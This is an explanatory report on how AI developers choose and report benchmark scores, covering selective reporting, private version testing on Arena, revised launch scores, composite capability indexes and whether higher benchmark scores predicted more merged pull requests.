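The team's other evidence is that criticism of a test doesn't seem to make it less popular. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after that report. But the test was published in January 2025, so its use would probably have grown during the year anyway.

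In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 137 of the 500 questions it checked from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Some of the flags may be wrong. Still, Humanity's Last Exam is the one that two of the three companies show. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of about seven questions, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam in Anthropic's table range from 57.2% to 74.2%. Developers seem to keep a test that still separates models even when its answers are less reliable.

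Saturation is a common reason to replace a benchmark, and it now happens quickly. A single new model left almost no room for improvement on ARC-AGI-3. Another reason is that models gain new abilities. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the 2025 data were published that year, as developers began to sell models that carry out long tasks.

Developers also drop tests because they find faults in them. SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, was the seventh most popular benchmark of 2025, but OpenAI later stopped using it internally because its grading was unreliable. Wang and colleagues' agent independently flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples of this. SWE-bench Verified appears in none of the three late-2026 tables.

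Differences between products explain some of the rest. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for difficult technical work, and most of its table covers coding, science and office projects. These tests are useful to its intended customers, but a marketing department would choose them too, so the company's motive can't be inferred from the choice of tests alone. Baack and colleagues studied the announcements and did not observe how companies chose the tests. The strongest support for their view is the changing labels, since a test doesn't need a new name just because models have improved.

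A missing score is also weak evidence of a poor result. Agarwal and Jain note that Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 5 on the coding test DeepSWE, which left GPT-5.6 Sol as the best model in their comparison. OpenAI later published results for both models on version 1.1 of the test, where Opus 5 scored 73.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%. Agarwal and Jain point out that companies may leave out a test because it is saturated, because of its cost, or for strategic reasons.

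Companies also report some losses. OpenAI's tables compare Astra with rival models on 27 rows, and Astra trails at least one rival on five of them, including Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis index. Gemini 4 Carbon trails a rival company's model on 2 of 17 rows, and Fable 5.2 on 1 of 11. Each new model therefore leads or ties on most rows of its own developer's table. Developers could produce this pattern by choosing favorable benchmarks, but ordinary progress could also produce it, because a company announcing a new model mostly compares it with older ones.

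## Does selective reporting make models look better than they are?

Selective reporting can make a model look better than an equally good rival, but it is much less effective at hiding a large difference in ability. Developers can choose which benchmarks to publish, which version of a model to test and which rival scores to print beside their own. The best-documented cases involve the last two choices. Two attempts to measure inflated scores found little inflation, but neither could have detected an advantage as small as the gaps that often separate leading models.

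### Eight wins out of 20

Suppose two companies release equally good models and test them on the same 20 benchmarks. Each model has a 50% chance of winning each benchmark, regardless of the results on the others. Each company then publishes only the benchmarks its own model won.

The chance of exactly *k* wins is the number of ways to pick *k* benchmarks out of 20, divided by 2^20. Adding these chances for *k* from 8 to 20 gives each company an 87% chance of at least eight wins. Both companies have at least eight if the first wins between 8 and 12, which has a 74% chance. So about three times out of four, each company could publish an announcement listing at least eight benchmarks, all of which it won, and every score would be correct.

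Selection can also help a weaker model, but its power fades as the gap in ability grows:

| Weaker model's chance of winning each benchmark | At least 8 wins out of 20 | At least 3 wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equally good) | 87% | over 99% |
| 40% | 58% | over 99% |
| 30% | 23% | 96% |
| 20% | 3% | 79% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 32% |

A model that loses on 80% of benchmarks will usually still have three wins to report if it is tested on enough of them. A short list of wins is therefore much weaker evidence than a long one.

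OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all included at least one loss to a rival in the benchmark tables of their late-2026 announcements. But leaving out only some losses still makes a model look better against its rivals than it is.

### When benchmarks agree with each other

The calculation assumes that results on different benchmarks are independent. In practice, a model that wins one benchmark tends to win others, so the company with the weaker model has fewer wins to choose from.

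Suppose the gap between the two models on each benchmark is √*r* *s* + √(1 − *r*) *e*, where *s* is the same for all 20 benchmarks, *e* is drawn separately for each one, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The gaps on any two benchmarks then correlate at *r*.

When *r* = 0.5, the first model's chance of winning each benchmark for a given *s* is the share of a bell curve that lies below *s*. Because *s* follows the same curve, this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so each total from 0 to 20 wins has a probability of 1/21. A given company has at least eight wins in 13 of the 21 cases, and both companies do in only five.

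Correlation between benchmarks also shrinks the lead that selection can create. If two models are equally good on average and a company publishes its model's eight best results out of 20, that model's average lead on those eight is 0.93√(1 − *r*) standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation.

| Correlation between gaps | One company has at least 8 wins | Both do | Average lead on the 8 best |
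|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 74% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 24% | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 8% | 0.29 |

Benchmark scores typically correlate at about 0.9 in samples that mix weak and strong models. Among close competitors, the narrower range of scores can lower the correlation to 0.5 or less, which is nearer the top of the table. Selective reporting is therefore most effective at making a model look better than it is when buyers are comparing similar models, which is when they most need help.

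### Benchmarks that developers publish and those they don't

If developers tend to publish scores on benchmarks where their models do well, or train specifically for the benchmarks they publish, models should look stronger on published benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with 19 benchmarks created since 2024. Nine of these, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath (a test of very difficult mathematics), each had a published score from at least one of eight large developers, while the other ten had no published scores from any of the eight.

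The team estimated each model's ability twice, once from each group of benchmarks, on a scale where the leading models gain about 0.55 units a year. They put one benchmark in both groups to connect the two sets of estimates, and repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

Models looked 0.12 units better on the published benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a quarter. When they divided the benchmarks into groups at random, they got a difference at least this large about 22% of the time on average, so the result is not statistically significant.

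This is good evidence against massive inflation but much weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a difference below about 0.2 units would not have stood out from the random groupings. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other, so a developer that gained 0.12 units on its rivals could pass several of them.

The method would also miss an advantage that all models share, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability. If special training helped every model equally on the published tests, the method could treat those tests as easier and leave its estimates of the models' abilities unchanged. This training would not change the ranking, but it would make progress on those tests look faster than progress in general.

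Another limit is that the study counted a benchmark as published for every model once any developer had reported a score on it. If OpenAI reported a test and Anthropic left it out because Claude did badly, the test would still count as published for both. The study therefore gives more evidence about training for well-known benchmarks than about which results each company leaves out. It also excluded MMLU, which dates from 2020. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of the researchers, though the team has released its code.

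### A developer that paid for its benchmark

A company can also influence which benchmarks exist. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and presented its FrontierMath result as a breakthrough. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had agreed with Epoch AI, which built it, to keep this secret until o3's release. The companies' safeguard was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its model on the problems.

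Branford and Kraft argue that this deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing. They present no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and they acknowledge that intentional misconduct is hard to prove. The secrecy did harm even if o3's score was accurate, because readers could not take the conflict of interest into account. Even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on a test could gain an advantage from seeing the questions, for instance by using them to decide which version of its model to release.

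### Running developers' tests again

Outsiders can check a published score by repeating the test. Epoch AI did this on GPQA Diamond for one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best model for which it had its own result:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
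| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. However, its own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant, and a developer could have added 3 points to every score without being detected.

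Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, and the seven reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average. If each score were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of the seven would be too high about 6% of the time. Developers' scores may therefore be slightly inflated, but an average inflation of as much as 5 points looks very unlikely.

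A repeat test can reveal a wrong score, an unusual protocol or a special version of the model that the public never received. But it can't reveal that a developer left out ten other benchmarks, or trained several versions and released the one with the best GPQA Diamond score. That version would probably do well in the repeat test too.

### Choosing among versions of a model

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets developers test unreleased models under code names. A developer can enter several versions, see how voters rate them and release the one that did best.

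Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how often this happened. They collected matchups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates, because models sometimes misidentify their makers.

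When a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the highest rating, that rating will be too high even if all the versions are equally good, because the developer has picked the luckiest one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of 50 by 2.25.

Researchers and LMArena disagree about how many rating points this adds. Singh and colleagues simulated the process, but their paper gives two incompatible results, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose themselves. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000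 votes.

A rough calculation supports the operators' figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 6. The best of 50 equally good versions would then be rated about 14 points too high. A 14-point lead corresponds to an expected vote share of about 52% instead of 50%, which is a small difference but could decide the order of nearly tied models.

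Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise, but a developer that enters two copies and keeps the higher rating benefits from that noise.

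Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were further apart, scoring 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site, argues that this kind of selection is not a problem because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

The argument is sound if the best model for Arena voters is also the best for everyone else. Singh and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is. They trained three copies of a model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the Arena. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while the MMLU score went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%.

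LMArena points out that a language model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure what human voters would prefer. The flat MMLU scores are unsurprising, because practice in conversation teaches few academic facts. The experiment shows that a developer can raise a model's score a lot on one kind of test without raising its MMLU score, but it doesn't show whether the extra training made the model more useful in ordinary conversation.

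The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favored companies knew they could test many versions. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as their paper acknowledges. LMArena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

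Private testing remains common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones. According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. The site now marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release. Because these new votes are independent of the ones the developer used to choose a version, they remove the boost from lucky results in private testing. The developer still benefits from having picked the version that best suits Arena voters, and readers still don't see how the other versions did.

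Readers also select when they look only at the top of a leaderboard, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examines this effect with data modeled on a public leaderboard of open models. When the researchers varied the prompts, the model in first place was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the test. Luck affects which model comes first even if every developer enters only one version and reports every score.

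### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, which surprised users who had tried the model and found it weaker than some below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and now require a developer that announces a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

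*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article (Forlini, 2026), reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores by testing an internal version. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft quote him saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

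Using a different version for each benchmark is more misleading than using one good version for all of them. Suppose one version scores 80% on coding and 70% on conversation, and another scores 70% and 80%. A developer that reports the better score on each test can claim 80% on both, although no customer can get a model that scores this well. It is unclear from LeCun's remark how much the practice raised Llama 4's scores. The effect seems to have been limited on GPQA Diamond, at least, since Epoch AI's own test gave a score within 3 points of Meta's.

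### Choosing the figures for comparison

A developer can also make its model look better through the scores it reports for rivals, as Google did with GPT-4's MMLU score in its blog post on Gemini Ultra. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) describes two more examples involving MMLU.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's 86.8% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4%. This and the other GPT-4 figures in the comparison came from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the improved GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. He considered Anthropic's choice reasonable because the company used OpenAI's published figures and mentioned in a footnote that others had reported higher ones. He also thought Opus was slightly better in practice.

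OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o compared its MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with written reasoning, with rivals' scores obtained without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus was therefore 1.9 points in the announcement but 0.4 points under equal conditions. OpenAI disclosed in the caption that GPT-4o had used written reasoning, but readers would have had to know already that the rivals had not.

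The launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 produced a more unusual case. OpenAI published its announcement, withdrew it and published it again within a few hours, and several of the scores had changed. Forlini compared archived copies of the page:

| Score | First copy | After republication | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
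| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's private ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% in every version, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6 because OpenAI changed Fable's score.

OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores. Some of the changes support this account, because they did not favor Astra. The higher ExploitBench score made Astra's predecessor look better, and on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised the scores of Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who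 leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical. They told Forlini that companies can re-run tests under different conditions to get higher scores, and that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Noise of a few points, which OpenAI offers as an explanation, can also be used to raise reported scores. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer that runs the test five times and reports the best result gains 2.3 points on average. OpenAI's page states that its scores are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, but there is no evidence that the company also picked the best of several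 identical runs.

A larger difference came from the scaffold. OpenAI's headline score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, got that result with OpenAI's scaffold but only 62.7% with its own standard scaffold. According to Forlini, Astra was still ahead of every other publicly released model at the lower score. But comparing the 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard scaffold overstates Astra's lead by about 37 points.

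## Do combined scores predict real performance better than a single benchmark?

A combined score probably predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks better than a typical single benchmark does, though the main evidence is a small test. Combining scores doesn't settle which of two closely matched models is better, because the answer can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Two studies from November 2026 also found that models' scores poorly predicted differences in the work people got from the models.

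### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

A composite index turns a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. Effects specific to one test, such as faulty answers or a lucky choice of questions, partly cancel out in the average. If *K* standardized benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, their average correlates with the ability they share at

√(*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)).

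If *r* is 0.5, which is plausible for models of similar strength, one benchmark correlates with the shared ability at 0.71, an average of five at 0.91, and an average of ten at 0.95.

But a job may also need abilities that the benchmarks don't share. Suppose job performance correlates at 0.7 with the shared ability and has no other connection to the benchmarks. A single benchmark would then correlate with job performance at 0.71 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49, and an average of five at 0.64, but adding more benchmarks could not raise the correlation above 0.7. A single test that closely resembled the job might predict performance better. Averaging also does not remove errors that the benchmarks share, such as the effect of training a model heavily on exam questions.

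### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average is only fair if every model has taken every test, which is rarely the case. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the models. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

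Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. As before, σ is the S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, 73% if it is one unit above, and 88% if it is two units above.

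Researchers start with only the scores and have to work out everything else from them. Here is a small example with three models and three tests:

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 50% | no score |
| Q | no score | 73% | 27% |
| R | no score | no score | 50% |

For simplicity, this example sets every slope to 1 and the easy test's difficulty to 0. P's 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2. P scored 50% on the medium test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Q's 73% on the medium test puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at 3, and its 27% on the hard test puts the hard test's difficulty at 4. R scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4. R is therefore two units better than P, although they have no test in common. From these values, R should score about 98% on the easy test, and P about 12% on the hard one.

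Real scores rarely agree this exactly. Suppose Q also took the easy test and scored 93%. That score alone would put Q's capability at 2.6 instead of 3. Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. If we ignore the penalty and keep the difficulties fixed, the best estimate for Q is about 2.99. The easy test has little effect on the estimate because its curve is nearly flat at Q's level. Raising Q's capability from 2.6 to 3 raises the predicted score by only 2 points on the easy test, but by more than 8 on the medium one.

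MMLU now has the same problem with leading models. A benchmark's influence on a model's estimate depends on the square of the curve's steepness at that model's level. If a model scores 92% on MMLU and 50% on another test with the same slope parameter, the other test has about 12 times as much influence. MMLU can still help place older and weaker models on the scale, but it does little to separate the leading ones.

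The scores can't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous words, at 0 and its slope at 1. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, even after the researchers left out models with three or fewer scores. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

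The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says that only differences between scores are meaningful, and that a 10-point gap should in theory represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. However, the size of a gap depends on the shape of the curve used to relate capability to benchmark scores. On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 90% to 95% represents 0.75 units of capability, while a rise from 50% to 55% represents only 0.2. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two rises represent equal gains. It fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve). The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the distances between them.

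A model's index score can also change after its release, because Epoch AI refits all the data whenever new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, still behind Astra even though Fable had risen by as much as its earlier gap to first place.

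### A test against longer tasks

Ho and colleagues checked their combined score against METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. They randomly selected about 60% of the models, fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the combined score, and tested it on the remaining models. They did the same with single benchmarks.

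R², their measure of success, is the share of the variation in time horizons that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average for every model. The last column of the table converts R² into the share of model pairs that the predictions put in the right order, assuming the values follow a bell curve.

| Predictor | R² | Pairs in the right order |
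|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.85 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 | 83% |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 | 79% |

The paper gives no separate figure for MMLU. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared too few models with METR's data for the comparison.

The fitted line gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The time horizon doubles with every extra 0.19 units, or about 5 points on the published scale. This matches the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

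The advantage of the combined score is plausible but uncertain. Six of the 18 single benchmarks had a higher R², including FrontierMath at 0.97. Ho and colleagues discount these because each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined score. The combined score therefore had only about 26 models itself, which would leave about ten for the check. With so few, chance could easily produce the difference between 0.85 and 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², worse than guessing the average, although METR's tasks also involve software. The small sample probably explains this better than any weakness in the benchmark.

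The models also came out over several years, which raises the agreement here as it does between benchmarks, so the R² would probably be lower among models released in the same month. METR's tasks are also a benchmark, so predicting them well is evidence that the index extends to longer tasks, but not that it predicts how useful a model is at work.

### Fixed weights

Artificial Analysis decides in advance how much each test counts in its Intelligence Index. The weights are public, so anyone can recalculate the index, for example to leave out a test they don't care about. But when the company replaces a saturated test, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones.

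Readers can easily miss that an index has been updated. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison, reports that other comparisons showed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra 66–61 on an independent index. Those scores came from an outdated version of the index, and the models were tied on the current one.

Epoch AI's index can keep old tests and compare models released years apart. Its weights come from the fit, but the choice of benchmarks still affects them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. They also think their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Some scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, so Epoch AI also runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards.

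### Three tests and three winners

No method of combining scores can produce a neutral winner when models have different strengths. Suppose three models take an academic exam, a coding test and a test of office work:

| Model | Exam | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | **75** | 45 |
| C | 78 | 62 | **64** |

Each model wins one test. The table below shows the weighted averages if all the tests count equally, or if one test counts for half and the others for a quarter each:

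| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.0 | C |
| Exam counts for half | 72.5 | 70.0 | 70.5 | A |
| Coding counts for half | 65.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 | B |
| Office work counts for half | 62.5 | 61.3 | 67.0 | C |

Any model that wins a test outright can come first overall if that test has enough weight, so only a model that wins every test comes first under all weightings. Equal weights are also a choice, and they make little sense for a company that only wants help with code.

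A test's weight in a combined score can also differ from its actual influence on that score. If leading models' scores range from 88% to 92% on one test and from 30% to 70% on another, the second test can move an equally weighted average ten times as far as the first. Because leading models' MMLU scores are close together, an index that gave MMLU a large weight would still rank those models mostly by its other tests.

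The same thing happens with real models. Epoch AI also calculates versions of its index for particular fields. According to Lee, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable by 167 to 164 in software engineering. The software engineering score is more relevant to a software company than the general index.

Choosing which fields a combined score covers is another way of setting its weights. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a composite test of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this test, although they found it bad at software engineering, but it was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's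 index. A city council choosing a model would have reason to prefer a different set of fields from those in either test.

### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a collection of tests to an election in which the models are candidates and the tests are voters. Some indexes average the scores, while others use only each test's ranking and count how often one model beats another. For the second kind, a famous result from voting theory applies. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. In Zhang and Hardt's version, these are:

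- No single test decides the whole ranking.
- If every test ranks X above Y, so does the index.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tests rank those two models.
- The rule works for any possible set of rankings.

Counting wins fails the third condition. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, nine tests rank three models. From best to worst, four tests give the order 1, 2, 3, three give 2, 3, 1, and two give 3, 1, 2. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tests and model 3 on four, for a total of ten wins. Model 2 also has ten, and model 3 has seven.

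Adding a fourth model breaks the tie between models 1 and 2, even though every test still ranks the first three models in the same order. The fourth model loses to model 2 on all nine tests but beats model 1 on three, so model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17, but the rankings add up to 16. The order is the same either way.)

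Averages of scores avoid this problem but depend on each test's scale. In the example with models A, B and C, suppose someone doubles the length of the office test by adding tasks that no model can do. All three office scores fall by half, to 25, 22.5 and 32, and their order stays the same. But the equally weighted averages are now 59.2 for B, 58.3 for A and 57.3 for C, so C falls from first to last even though the added tasks don't distinguish between the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index should be less sensitive to such changes, because it estimates a separate slope and difficulty for each benchmark.

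Zhang and Hardt measured how far harmless changes of this kind could move models in the rankings produced by 18 collections of tests, including MMLU. They also measured each collection's diversity, meaning how much its tests disagree about the ranking. More diverse collections were more sensitive to the changes. The two extremes are a collection that repeats a single test, which is perfectly stable but no broader than that test, and a collection of random rankings, which has maximum diversity but is useless. None of the 18 achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between these extremes.

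The more an index covers, the more its ranking depends on technical choices. However, the sensitivity figures describe the worst changes the researchers could find, so ordinary revisions would usually change the ranking less.

### One number or several

The Epoch index assumes that one number can describe each model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. To look for specialization, they compared models' actual scores with their predicted scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images, which fits the "Claudiness" pattern described earlier.

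These differences are fairly small on most benchmarks with plenty of data. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81. A buyer can start with the general score and then check whether a model does better or worse than expected on tests that resemble the job.

A four-dimensional version of the index, from August 2026, gives each model separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version. One reason for adding dimensions is that people find many abstract puzzles easy but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and a single scale can't represent both.

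The extra dimensions need more data than developers and testers have produced. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and they did not determine a single solution, so the statistical model also needed assumptions, such as that new releases in a family tend to be better than old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs gave a different answer about how people compare with models as agents. No leading model had scores on the older question-answering tests that define the fourth dimension, so current models' scores on that dimension are mostly guesses based on the assumptions.

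### When developers lost their best model

Even a perfect summary of benchmark results may not predict what happens when people use a model in their own work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied this using a 19-day period, starting on June 12, 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

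Hua tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, on GitHub. A pull request is "merged" when someone accepts it into the project. The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, in order to remove changes that affected everyone. For example, if the share of merged requests fell by 2 percentage points among Fable users during the suspension and by 1 point among the others, only the 1-point difference would count as an effect of losing Fable.

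The study also covered five upgrades from one Claude model to the next, with 1,208 developers who switched. Here are the effects on the share of pull requests merged within seven days:

| Comparison | Effect, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5, compared with the suspension | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Five upgrades to a newer model | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |

Neither effect was statistically significant. Developers who upgraded also merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

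These results are weaker evidence against benchmarks than the paper's title suggests, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, the developers who later adopted it were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. The data are consistent with a gain of 4.3 points, which would have eliminated more than half of the pull requests not merged within that time. The range of estimates from the upgrades is narrower, but developers chose when to upgrade, and a fault in Anthropic's coding software affected one of the five upgrades.

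Merging is also an easy test to pass. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, but not how good it was or how many hours it took. After access returned, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, which would have diluted any benefit. For requests that used Fable, Hua estimates an effect of +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Only about 1% of merged requests made with Anthropic's tool named their model, and the study could use only those.

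Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give models tasks that older models can already do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* supports this with results from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Users merged about the same share of code from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of these harder projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%.

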